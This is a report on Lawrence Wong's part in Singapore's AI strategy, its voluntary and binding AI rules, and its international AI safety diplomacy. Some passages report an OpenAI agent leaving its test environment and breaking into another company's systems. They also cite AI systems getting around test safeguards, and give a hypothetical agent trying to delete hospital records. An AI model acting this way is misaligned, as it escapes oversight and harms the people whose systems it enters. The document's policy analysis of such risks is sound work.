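# Lawrence Wong on Singapore's National AI Strategy and AI governance

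## What is Singapore's National AI Strategy, and what part has Lawrence Wong played in it?

Singapore's National AI Strategy is the government's plan for developing artificial intelligence and using it across the economy and public services. The first version dates from 2019. Lawrence Wong launched the second, NAIS 2.0, on 4 December 2023, and the government updated it in May 2026.

At the 2023 launch, Wong was Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Finance. He became Prime Minister in May 2024 and kept the finance portfolio; the Prime Minister's Office (2026) still listed him in both posts in November 2026. Both posts let him shape AI policy. As finance minister, he presents the annual Budget, through which the government announced its main AI programmes of 2026. As Prime Minister, he can bring together ministries that would otherwise run separate AI plans. Josephine Teo, the Minister for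 Digital Development and Information, is responsible for much of the detail.

People in the debate often refer to "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and "AI agents", AI systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf with little supervision.

### The 2023 strategy

The 2019 strategy worked through national projects in fields such as education, healthcare and public safety. Generative AI, which writes text or code on request, then advanced so quickly that the government consulted more than 300 experts and organisations on a successor, NAIS 2.0. Its motto is "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023), the official release from what is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), sets out two goals. The first is excellence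 in selected areas of AI, with population health and climate change among the intended uses. The second is empowerment, which means ordinary people and firms should be able to use AI with confidence. Ten "enablers", including industry, research, talent, data and computing power, and 15 actions support these goals over three to five years.

In *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, Wong (2023) described the public good mainly as uplifting people and businesses, and gave no way to judge whether AI had served it. He was more specific about talent, which he divided into three groups. Creators are top researchers doing new work, and Singapore would recruit a small number of them. Practitioners are the data scientists and machine-learning engineers whom he called the backbone of AI. He wanted to more than triple their number to 15,000 by training locals and admitting foreign professionals.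 Users are the firms and workers who apply AI products in their work.

For industry, Wong wanted companies to open AI centres of excellence in Singapore. Many firms there ran AI one project at a time. A centre would do more lasting work, from developing models to deploying applications, and he hoped that some of it would benefit other firms in the same industry. In research he narrowed the focus to three areas where he thought Singapore could gain an edge:

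- responsible AI, which is safer, less biased, more reliable and open to audit;
- resource-efficient AI, which needs less data, computing power, energy and carbon;
- reasoning AI, which handles logical and physical concepts better and can explain its outputs.

The second of these addresses a weakness that Wong acknowledged in the same speech. He called Singapore "a tiny little island, with no natural resources", and said it could not compete head-on in size or public money, or match the major powers in raw computing power. He cited its skilled workforce, highly connected society and reputation as a place where things work as offsetting strengths. The speech also covered misuse and regulation, global rules and retraining.

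### From Smart Nation 2.0 to the National AI Missions

Wong returned to AI as Prime Minister on 1 October 2024, when he launched Smart Nation 2.0, the second round of a programme begun in 2014 to bring digital technology into government services, business and daily life. Wong (2024), in *PM Lawrence Wong at the Launch of Smart Nation 2.0*, named growth, community and trust as its three goals, and discussed AI mostly under growth. He said Singapore had over 150 AI research and product teams, and announced AI for Science, a programme that pairs AI researchers with scientists in fields such as biomedicine and materials. He also argued that the countries that gained most from earlier waves of technology were those that got it working across many industries, which were not always the countries that invented it.

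In *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*, the AI chapter of the Singapore Budget speech of 12 February 2026, Wong said that the country had to go beyond individual pilots and announced a National AI Council, which he would chair. He also announced National AI Missions in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. In each mission, the government picks hard problems in one sector and invites companies to solve them in Singapore.

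The council is useful largely because of who sits on it. The Ministry of Finance's *Annex C-1* (2026) names six ministers besides Wong, whose portfolios include trade, health, digital development, manpower, national development and transport. They commission and oversee the missions, and ease regulations and free up resources for them. For example, testing an automated system at an airport may require research money, a foreign investor and a change in transport rules, and no single ministry controls all three.

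Teo gave examples of the missions when she launched the update to the strategy on 20 May 2026. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* (Teo, 2026), she pointed to Changi Airport, where a new terminal will add room for about 50 million passengers a year. She said the airport will also need a new generation of air traffic management to handle more flights safely. For manufacturing, she cited digital twins, computer models of a factory that help engineers predict breakdowns and cut waste. According to the Singapore government's full update, published the same day, the four sectors produced around 40% of GDP in 2025. Wong had named all but connectivity in 2023 as places to scale up AI. His 2023 list also included education and public services, which the missions do not cover.

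On 18 November 2026, Gan Kim Yong, a Deputy Prime Minister and the chairman of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, gave more detail on the finance missions. He set out initiatives that MAS (2026) announced jointly with the Future of Finance Institute. Low (2026) reported in *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* that they concern financial crime, access to financing and safe transactions by AI agents.

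Teo described the May update as a "double-click" on the 2023 strategy rather than a reboot. It keeps the vision and the ten enablers, and refreshes the priority for each enabler. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) groups the ten priorities under three aims: transforming whole sectors and the public service, spreading AI among ordinary firms and workers, and making Singapore a hub for AI companies and researchers from abroad. The government has also committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and talent for 2025 to 2030. Some of the money will fund new research centres in public institutes, engineers, scholarships and early-career researchers.

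The emphasis has changed more than "double-click" suggests. NAIS 2.0 tried to get companies past small projects, while the missions try to change entire sectors. In 2023, specialists were scarce. By 2026, the Singapore government called the growing value of people outside AI the biggest shift since the launch. It wants accountants, lawyers and other professionals to become "AI bilingual", meaning expert in their own field and competent with AI. The update's list of research priorities keeps responsible and resource-efficient AI, drops reasoning AI, and adds agents and physical AI, the kind that runs robots.

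### Results against the 2023 targets

Few of the 2023 aims had numerical targets. Smart Nation's *Harnessing AI for the public good*, an official one-page list of actions, includes the target of 15,000 practitioners alongside aims that cannot be measured exactly, such as an "iconic" AI site and "significantly" more high-performance computing. Petir's *Singapore plans to build an AI talent pool*, on the website of the ruling People's Action Party, adds a five-year deadline for the practitioner target and a pilot group of five visiting professors. The Singapore government published most of the results in its May 2026 update.

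| Aim in NAIS 2.0 and its early programmes | Position in the May 2026 update |
|---|---|
| 15,000 AI practitioners within five years | "Good momentum"; no headcount |
| More company centres of excellence | Over 70 |
| Five visiting professors | Nine |
| Wider use of AI by firms | Small and medium firms: 4.2% in 2023, 14.5% in 2024. Larger firms: 44.0%, then 62.5% |
| Much more computing power | Expansion through cloud providers and a national supercomputer; no total |
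| An "iconic" site for the AI community | A pilot space, Lorong AI, open; a larger park, Kampong AI, planned |

The gap in the first row matters most because the target of 15,000 practitioners is the only hard figure in Wong's launch speech. The only count available covers one scheme. In a February 2026 parliamentary reply, MDDI (2026) said the AI Apprenticeship Programme had trained over 400 practitioners since 2018, which is under 3% of the target. The true total is surely far higher, because other schemes also train practitioners and companies hire them from abroad. Singapore also has until late 2028 to meet the target. But without a headcount, outsiders can't tell whether it is on course.

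The adoption figures are firmer and show a steep rise among small firms, but they cover only the strategy's first year and can't separate its effect from the general spread of chatbots at the time. They also count a firm that has tried one tool the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business. The count of centres similarly combines different kinds of work, from Sea's own models for its shopping platform to an Oracle centre where other companies train their staff. The shared centre for manufacturing, which opened in September 2024 and has supported close to 30 firms, is more telling. One of those firms, Sunningdale, built an AI system to spot defects, and early trials suggest it could save over S$150,000 a year per product.

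The programmes Wong announced in 2026 are at an earlier stage. Champions of AI, which helps firms rebuild their whole business around AI, starts with 24 companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to help companies adopt technology* (2026). More than 280 small businesses have taken part in a pilot that applies AI agents to marketing, sales and customer service. The wider goal is to bring AI into the operations of 10,000 enterprises over three years.

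### Why Wong prefers applications to frontier models

Wong explained the thinking behind the strategy most plainly on 8 June 2026, in a dialogue held by the Singapore Press Club (2026). He said a small city should be an "AI application hub", where companies test models and applications in real use and then scale them up, rather than try to build the biggest and best frontier models, which is "not our competitive advantage". The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026) has the fullest quotations.

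He had said nearly the same in the February Budget speech, and his 2023 remark about computing power had already suggested the same view. *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment* (Yu, 2026) overstates how much the policy has changed. Singapore does build its own models, but the two that the government funds, SEA-LION and MERaLiON, are meant for Southeast Asian languages and accents that the large developers cover poorly.

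Wong's best argument for using AI heavily is the shortage of workers. *AI can be 'game changer' in cities like S'pore* (Devaraj, 2026) reports him saying that employers in Singapore are always looking for people and that the country cannot simply keep importing labour. With staff this scarce, automation can raise output without taking anyone's job. Wong gave the example of logistics, where the airport and seaports would still need their workers but could handle far more traffic. He added that to achieve this, organisations have to redesign their processes around AI, which takes time, rather than just run chatbots.

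The case for leaving frontier models to others rests on Singapore's size, since the labour shortage alone does not justify it. Wong argued that a country that cannot do everything has to be exceptional in a few things that matter to the world. He cited semiconductors as the example to follow, as Singapore supplies a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of its chip-making equipment. Being small can even help with AI applications. The Budget speech promised that research funders, regulators and investment agencies would work together so that companies could test and deploy AI faster than in many larger countries.

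But a hub for applications depends on models and chips that other countries control. Teo has come close to making this objection herself. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026* (2026), she noted that only a handful of countries develop the most advanced models, and in May she warned that reduced access would put small countries at a disadvantage. That same month, the opposition MP Louis Chua asked whether the government had access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had limited it to selected organisations (Epoch AI, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", June 2026). Teo's written answer, in the Workers' Party's *Written answers to WP's oral questions and written questions* (2026), referred Chua to a reply she had given in Parliament the day before.

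Chips raise the same difficulty. The national research supercomputer ASPIRE 2A+ runs on 320 processors from the American firm NVIDIA, and future supply is uncertain, according to the update. Amazon's cloud business plans to spend S$23.5 billion in Singapore by 2028, and Microsoft plans to spend S$7.0 billion by 2029. This will add more machines in the country, but American companies will control them.

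Building a frontier model in Singapore would not solve this problem, since it would take many more of the same imported chips. The objection is therefore more a reason to add safeguards to Wong's choice than to reject it, and the government has added some. A new supercomputer, ASPIRE 2B, will form part of a platform that also uses cloud services and partner centres abroad, and research into resource-efficient AI could help the country do more with the chips it can get. SEA-LION's developers have worked with both Alibaba and Google, so they do not rely on one country's laboratories. These measures would ease a shortage of computing power, but they would do little for a Singaporean bank or hospital if a foreign company, or its government, decided to withhold the strongest models from other countries.

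## Which dangers from AI does Wong see, and how would he regulate it at home?

In 2023, Wong spoke publicly about the dangers of AI misuse and malfunction. He has since also warned of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. His views on regulation have changed less. He still wants to let firms experiment, set limits where a failure would do serious damage, and revise the rules often. Singapore has no general AI law. It has voluntary guidance on how organisations build and use AI, and binding laws on particular harms.

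### From scams to loss of control

At the launch of NAIS 2.0 in December 2023, Wong listed deepfakes (fake images, video or audio that pass for real), scams, cyber-attacks and misinformation as ways people could misuse AI. He also worried about malfunctions, saying that a model might work well 99% of the time but the other 1% could still "wreak havoc". He expected machines to eventually gain human-level cognitive abilities, self-awareness and independent decision-making. He said this would have profound implications for society, but did not list it as a danger.

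By 2026 he was describing the dangers on that list as everyday problems. In *PM Lawrence Wong at SGLaw200 Youth Forum*, Wong (2026) told young Singaporeans at Singapore Management University on 13 May that more sophisticated scams, deepfakes that destroy reputations and fast-spreading misinformation were "already here". He went further about misinformation on 8 June, saying that if people can no longer agree on basic facts, it becomes "impossible to hold a society together", as Ng (2026) reported in *PM Wong on population, AI-enabled disinformation*.

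The larger change came in August, at the National Day Rally, the Prime Minister's main annual address. Wong (2026), in *National Day Rally 2026*, said that an OpenAI agent had recently left its test environment and broken into another company's systems, though no one had told it to attack. He called such developments "unsettling" and promised that people would remain in control. The incident fits neither of his 2023 worries, since nobody had misused the agent and it had done more than give a wrong answer. A month later he wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", in a post covered by AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026).

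On 8 October, at the Forbes Global CEO Conference, Wong named loss of control of powerful, autonomous systems as a separate risk. He also spoke of people using AI to cause huge damage through bioterrorism, cyber-attacks or weapons of mass destruction, according to *S’pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely* (Devaraj, 2026). Of these dangers, only cyber-attacks had been on the 2023 list.

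Wong did not say in any of these speeches how likely loss of control is or how soon it might come. As of 6 October, there had been no reported cyber-attack by an unsupervised AI agent on Singapore's government agencies (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). But the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety because, as Wong said later that month, knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, while the organisations that use them run into failures and near misses that existing reporting rules may not cover (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

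### The case against both extremes

In the 2023 speech, Wong started his argument about regulation with social media. He said that governments had largely left it alone and that "everyone is paying the price" in cyber-bullying, misinformation and damage to young people's mental health. But he thought it would also be a mistake to impose strict rules on AI at once, because AI is a very general technology whose future uses are hard to predict, and regulators cannot keep up with every change or work out all the answers. For example, he thought that licensing AI systems only if they were proved to cause no harm would very likely "choke off all potential innovation".

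In his 2023 speech, Wong proposed a middle course. Singapore would create regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. Guard rails would keep these experiments from causing "systemic risks", and the government would update its rules as the technology changed. He did not say which risks count as systemic, so a firm could not tell from the speech when a guard rail would apply to it. He kept to this approach in the February 2026 Budget, promising to "review regulations and create sandboxes", as quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore to Form National AI Council Chaired by PM Wong*.

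Wong is willing to impose rules on an industry once he thinks it has failed to police itself. At the 2026 rally, he said one in six people aged 10 to 24 in Singapore show signs of problematic social media use. Most platforms set a minimum age of 13 but rely on users to state their own age, which he said was "just not good enough". The government will require reliable age checks and safer design for teenagers. The government may also raise the minimum age for any platform whose safeguards remain inadequate.

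The social media comparison supports firmer AI rules than Singapore now has. Social media's harms took years to become clear, and by then the platforms had hundreds of millions of young users and little reason to change. A government that fully applied this lesson would place some duties on AI companies before the damage is obvious. Wong's point about unpredictable uses is a good argument against detailed rules for particular products, but a much weaker one against duties to test systems and report serious failures, which are useful however people use the technology.

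### Licensing and milder rules

Wong is right about the licence he described, because no developer could prove that a general-purpose AI system will never cause harm, just as no carmaker could prove that its cars will never crash. But governments can ask for much less than such proof. Mandatory testing requires a developer to look for specified dangers and disclose what it finds, and in an audit an outsider checks the work.

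Milder rules of this kind already existed when he spoke. Weeks earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an order, since revoked, that required developers of AI systems that could affect American security, the economy, health or safety to share test results with the government before release. GovInsider's *The UK’s AI Safety Summit takes cutting-edge AI as seriously*, a report on a meeting that Teo attended, described the order. Wong's licensing example does not apply to a rule like Biden's.

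His point about unpredictable uses partly applies to mandatory tests. Testers can miss dangers no one has thought of, and a fixed list of tests soon goes out of date. Testing is also harder for a start-up to afford than for Google. These are good reasons to revise the tests often and to keep the most demanding ones for the most powerful systems. Wong already accepts that rules need frequent revision.

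He has since supported compulsory checks himself. On 12 October 2026, at a conference held by the Singaporean bank DBS, he advocated independent governing boards and mandatory audits for frontier AI developers, according to AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026). He still wanted to avoid "stifling innovation", as he had in 2023, but he no longer used that concern only to argue against regulation. The two positions are compatible, because requiring an audit is far less strict than requiring proof of harmlessness. But he offered the audits as a step towards global oversight, and did not commit Singapore to requiring them on its own.

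### Frontier development and everyday uses

At the Forbes conference, Wong explained why he treats the two levels differently. Devaraj reported that Wong divides AI safety into two parts. The first is the development of frontier AI, which carries the risks of loss of control and mass-casualty misuse, and he wants international rules for it. The second is the application of AI, where requirements vary by sector and national regulators can set them.

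This division suits a country that mostly applies models built elsewhere. A Singaporean law would have little influence on how an American or Chinese laboratory trains its next model, but Singapore can decide whether a hospital may use that model to read scans, or what a bank must check before using it to approve loans.

Wong's example of sector regulation is self-driving vehicles, which Singapore is trying out in Punggol, a residential district. The trials help the authorities learn what the safety requirements should be. Regulators will then oversee a gradual rollout, which is also meant to give existing drivers time to adjust. At the rally, Wong cited the precedent of ride-hailing apps, which Singapore had welcomed more than ten years earlier while setting rules for fair competition. He said Punggol residents already wanted more routes, more pick-up points and a 24-hour service. He was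 also keen to do more because bus drivers are hard to recruit, but said that safety came first and that the government would scale up "once the technology is proven".

Singapore's rule for self-driving cars is stricter than Wong's general remarks on AI. It holds back wide use until there is evidence that the cars are safe, though it doesn't demand proof that they will never hurt anyone. Innovation continues under this rule, which is a good argument for required testing in other fields where a mistake can injure someone.

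Other uses of AI are harder to supervise in this way. A car has a single purpose, and people notice when it crashes, but a hiring tool can wrongly reject good applicants for years before anyone sees a pattern. An AI agent that reads a person's email, books a flight and pays for it does not belong to any one sector. Many applications also run on the same few frontier models, so a flaw in one model could affect banks and hospitals at the same time. Wong made a similar point in 2023, saying that one model's failure could have effects around the world.

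Government plans already span the two parts. In plans that ministries presented to Parliament in March 2026, Singapore pledged to "progressively strengthen safeguards" for high-risk, high-impact systems such as frontier models, according to *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

### Voluntary guidance

The Model AI Governance Framework, which guides organisations that build or use AI, is the oldest part of Singapore's approach. The first version, from 2019, set out principles for explainable, fair and human-centric AI. The government extended it to generative AI in 2024 and to AI agents on 22 January 2026, when Teo presented the new version at Davos. In the new version, the regulator that wrote it, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the risks of agents and the best ways so far to reduce them. The US-ASEAN Business Council's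 *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a non-binding framework and the first of its kind in the world.

According to a guide from the law firm HSF Kramer, the version for agents recommends that organisations combine technical and non-technical controls so that they stay accountable for what their agents do. *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment* (Galvez, 2026) reports that Teo announced an update within four months. One advantage of voluntary guidance over legislation is that it is easy to revise this quickly.

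The framework comes with AI Verify, a software toolkit that companies can use to test their AI systems and produce standardised reports for regulators and others. IMDA launched a pilot in May 2022, and a foundation took over the work in June 2023 with seven leading members: IMDA itself, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. These dates and names come from *Singapore: The Improbable Nation*, an anonymous history website. Industry members can help keep the tests practical, but they have an interest in tests that their own products will pass. Testing is also voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can skip it.

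In finance, MAS has published an AI risk toolkit with case studies from DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* quotes DBS as saying that it assesses how much each use of AI matters and puts it under oversight. For consumers, IMDA published guidelines in July 2026 on using generative AI chatbots. The guidelines are built around an information card for each product, according to Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026).

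### Binding law

The binding rules that cover AI are general laws that apply to everyone. The Personal Data Protection Act 2012, for example, protects personal data whether a person or an AI model handles it. *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training* (Lee, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the commission that enforces the Act proposed that organisations tell people specifically when they use personal data to train AI, instead of relying on broad privacy notices. A week later, Singapore Business Review's *PDCP sets guardrails for personal data in GenAI development* (2026) reported that the commission had issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI.

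In his May 2026 speech, Wong also cited Singapore's laws against online falsehoods and against speech that incites racial or religious hatred. These laws make Singapore stricter about what people publish with AI than about how companies build it. Wong acknowledged that critics find them too restrictive, but said that countries that were once more permissive are now tightening their own laws.

Singapore is also tightening its cybersecurity rules. Rajah & Tann Asia explains that by the end of 2027, owners of critical information infrastructure (the computer systems behind essential services) must obtain the highest level of a national cybersecurity certificate for their other business systems.

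| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework (2019, 2024, 2026) | Building and using AI, including generative AI and agents | Voluntary |
| AI Verify (2022) | Testing of AI systems | Voluntary |
| Chatbot guidelines (2026) | Information for consumers | Guidance |
| Personal Data Protection Act (2012) | Personal data, including data used in AI | Binding |
| Laws on online falsehoods and on racial or religious hatred | Harmful content, however people make it | Binding |
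| Certification for owners of critical infrastructure | Security of their other business systems | Binding; deadline end of 2027 |

### Responsibility for harm

In his May 2026 speech, Wong asked who should be held accountable when an AI system makes a wrong medical diagnosis or a self-driving car kills someone. It could be the developer, the writer of the algorithms, the company that deployed the system or the person who used it, and neither the guidance nor the existing laws settle the question. Wong said that legal frameworks "were not designed for a world where machines can make consequential decisions", and that Singapore would have to rethink its basic assumptions about liability. He didn't say who should be liable, but he warned that a slow response could leave people hurt and a hasty one could stifle innovation.

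He was firmer about courts and judgment, where he said machines can assist, analyse and recommend, but humans must always decide questions of responsibility, fairness and justice. In October he extended this principle to AI in general, saying that accountability and critical decisions must stay with humans, according to AsiaOne.

Liability matters a great deal to a voluntary system because a company that knows it will pay for the harm its AI does has a strong reason to test the AI carefully, even if no regulator requires it. That reason weakens if the developer, the deploying company and the user can each blame the others. Clear liability rules would also avoid the problem Wong saw in licensing, since a firm could launch a product without first proving it harmless.

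In November 2026 Tin Pei Ling, an MP from Wong's party, raised a motion in Parliament on digital identity that covered who is accountable for AI agents. Jasmin Lau, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, replied that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards, as AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reported.

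### Can voluntary guidance do enough?

The main objection to voluntary guidance is that careless firms can ignore it, and the people AI affects often have no say in whether they do. In June 2026, Lau said in *MOS Jasmin Lau’s Speech at KPMG Singapore’s Launch of Trusted AI Centre* that anyone whose loan, job shortlisting or medical referral depends on an AI system has a right to understand the reasons for the result, and to challenge it if something goes wrong. A voluntary framework can encourage companies to respect that right but can't require them to.

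Alex Yeo, another MP from the ruling party, asked about this gap in July. The updated strategy says the government will "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". According to the parliamentary record published by MDDI, Yeo asked which risks would trigger regulation, and whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as those about employment.

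The government defends its approach by arguing that existing law already covers much of what AI regulation would need to address. Teo said in May 2024 that Singapore was "not starting at ground zero", as quoted in the Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure*. The institute adds that Singapore has a strong record of enforcing its laws, and that trust that companies can demonstrate may partly substitute for a general AI statute. Teo has also argued that people won't use a technology they don't trust, so guidelines, updated laws and technical standards all help adoption, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*.

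This defence works best where customers can choose. A bank buying software can ask for an AI Verify report and go to another seller if refused. A job applicant can't do that, and may never learn that an AI system rejected the application. For such decisions, there is a strong case for compulsory human oversight and a legal right of challenge, neither of which would require the sort of licence that Wong rejected.

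The government has moved in this direction. Teo raised the idea of AI safety regulation in a LinkedIn post on 17 September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). CNA reported that by 6 October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. Mandatory testing before wide use would be a natural first step, since Singapore already requires it for self-driving cars.

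## What does Wong want countries to agree on, and what has Singapore done towards it?

Wong wants governments to set common safety rules for the companies that develop frontier AI and to share what they learn when AI systems fail. He has said since 2023 that AI governance should ideally be global, but at first he asked for little more than compatible national guidelines.

### From like-minded countries to the United Nations

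At the launch of NAIS 2.0 in December 2023, Wong argued for global governance of AI because a single model's failure could have effects everywhere. He did not expect it soon, since countries increasingly saw AI as "a zero-sum game" that would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. He said Singapore accepted this, and he therefore wanted "like-minded countries" to start together.

The work he described was modest, and none of it would have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Singapore would help to set "rules of the road", for example by making national frameworks compatible, so that a company following one country's guidance would not have to start again in another. It had already done this with the United States. He also promised research with Britain's new AI Safety Institute and support for discussions at the United Nations and the World Economic Forum.

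At the National Day Rally in August 2026, Wong said that common rules were becoming harder to agree on because the major powers were racing to get ahead of one another. He said Singapore would keep looking for common ground, bring countries and companies together, and "build coalitions around practical safeguards". This is more open than the 2023 idea of a group of like-minded countries, which would probably leave out China. Any government or company can join a coalition on, for example, testing whether models can help make weapons. Wong did not say which safeguards he had in mind.

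According to Devaraj, Wong went further on 8 October and said that the rules and standards for developing frontier AI have to be international, perhaps under the United Nations. He welcomed an American decision to appoint a task force on the subject, but did not think national rules would be enough.

His foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had raised the UN option first. On 26 September he told the General Assembly that countries should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). A framework convention is a broad treaty that settles principles and institutions and leaves most details for later, as the UN did with climate change. Balakrishnan also said that AI may need an international body to set technical standards, and gave the telecommunications and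 nuclear energy agencies as examples. The proposal was less firm than the headline suggests, since Balakrishnan asked countries to explore the idea and Wong said only "perhaps".

Balakrishnan was blunter about a pause in AI development, saying it was "too late to call for a halt" given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He wanted rigorous tests before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong.

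### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Wong's most important international commitment on AI is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders cite recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in tests and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. They then make three requests:

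- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. The evaluators should have enough access to a model to judge its risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
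- UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The Call is a political statement and creates no legal duties. The leaders ask for "mandatory" testing as part of the companies' own protocols, without saying who would enforce it, and they ask UN members only to explore a new institution. Garekar therefore exaggerated in describing the Call as seeking binding international oversight in place of corporate self-regulation. A body that could verify compliance would still go well beyond anything Wong proposed in 2023.

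Reports differ on how many countries signed, mainly because the Call stayed open after its launch. The original list has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and prime minister. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries besides the Commission. By late October, AsiaOne put the number at 22, including Singapore.

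The signatories include larger and non-European countries such as Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. But Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed as of September. Of these, the United States and China matter most, because their companies build nearly all of the models that the Call is about.

Wong announced in a social media post on 22 September that he had joined. He wrote that AI "holds tremendous promise" but must stay under human control, and that Singapore wanted to use it to benefit its people, with safeguards in place as the technology grows more powerful, AsiaOne reported. This was in line with what he had said at the rally. The request for mandatory testing was newer for him, as in 2023 he had proposed sandboxes and guard rails but not compulsory tests before release.

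Singapore requires none of what the Call asks of companies, since its Model AI Governance Framework and testing with AI Verify are voluntary. It cannot supervise how laboratories abroad train their models, but it could require an independent evaluation before a ministry, hospital or bank uses a frontier model for important work. Developers might ignore this requirement from Singapore alone, but that would be harder if Germany, Canada and the other signatories adopted it too. The requirement would also give Wong a better answer to anyone who asks why he wants tests abroad that Singapore does not require.

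### A pilot for reporting incidents

On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, Wong made the more practical proposal of an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He modelled it on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes so that others can avoid the same mistake. AsiaOne reported that interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to record. They would then look for a secure way to exchange reports, and consider a wider system only after learning what works.

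The pilot would gather reports from organisations that use AI, to add to what developers disclose. For example, a hospital might find that an agent had tried to delete patient records and failed only because it lacked permission. Since nobody was hurt, the hospital might have no duty to report it, and a hospital in another country could have the same fault a month later.

EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and that Wong wanted the exchange to respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. He also suggested small groups of countries from different regions take the lead on particular tasks. Finland and Norway said experts from interested countries would continue the discussions, but gave no timetable and did not say the pilot had been accepted.

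This is the most promising of Wong's international ideas because it can start without the United States or China. The participating countries already have the information, since their own organisations use the models. Reports from users could reveal some failures inside a laboratory, though not everything that happens there. In the OpenAI case that Wong described at the rally, the company whose systems the agent broke into could have filed a report, regardless of what OpenAI chose to disclose.

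The main weakness is that organisations may not want to admit to failures. A bank gains little by telling a foreign regulator that its AI agent nearly sent money to the wrong accounts, and it may fear lawsuits or bad publicity. It would help if regulators promised to keep reports confidential and not to use them to punish the organisations that sent them. Wong's remarks on commercial sensitivities suggest that he sees part of this problem.

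Other Singaporean officials had already been working towards such agreement. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, told a forum on China that countries with different approaches to regulation could still agree on evaluation, incident reporting and communication to prevent reckless competition. *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that in October, in a closed-door meeting on the sidelines of a cybersecurity conference in Singapore, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report AI-enabled cyber-attacks faster and more openly.

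### Singapore as convener

Wong speaks for Singapore when heads of government meet. His ministers and agencies have done most of the technical and regional work.

| Work | Who led it for Singapore | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) | Digital ministry, as chair of the regional ministers' meeting | Voluntary guidance |
| AI Seoul Summit (May 2024) | Wong, in the leaders' session | Political statements |
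| AI Safety Institute (from 2024) | Digital ministry and IMDA | Research and joint tests |
| Singapore Consensus (2025, 2026) | Teo opened both meetings; researchers set the priorities | Shared research agenda |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Wong | Political statement |
| UN framework convention (September 2026) | Balakrishnan | An idea to explore |
| Incident-reporting pilot (October 2026) | Wong | A proposal |

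The Seoul summit took place within a week of Wong becoming Prime Minister. He took part online at the invitation of the South Korean president and the British prime minister, according to *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The summit continued the AI safety work that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park in 2023 and extended it to other parts of AI governance.

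Singapore's best-known contribution is the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared priorities for AI safety research. The first version came out of a meeting in April 2025. Minister Josephine Teo noted that the meeting coincided with an international AI conference that brought some 8,500 participants to Singapore, which made it easier to gather the right people (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*). *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article by IMDA officials, reports over 100 contributors from 11 countries.

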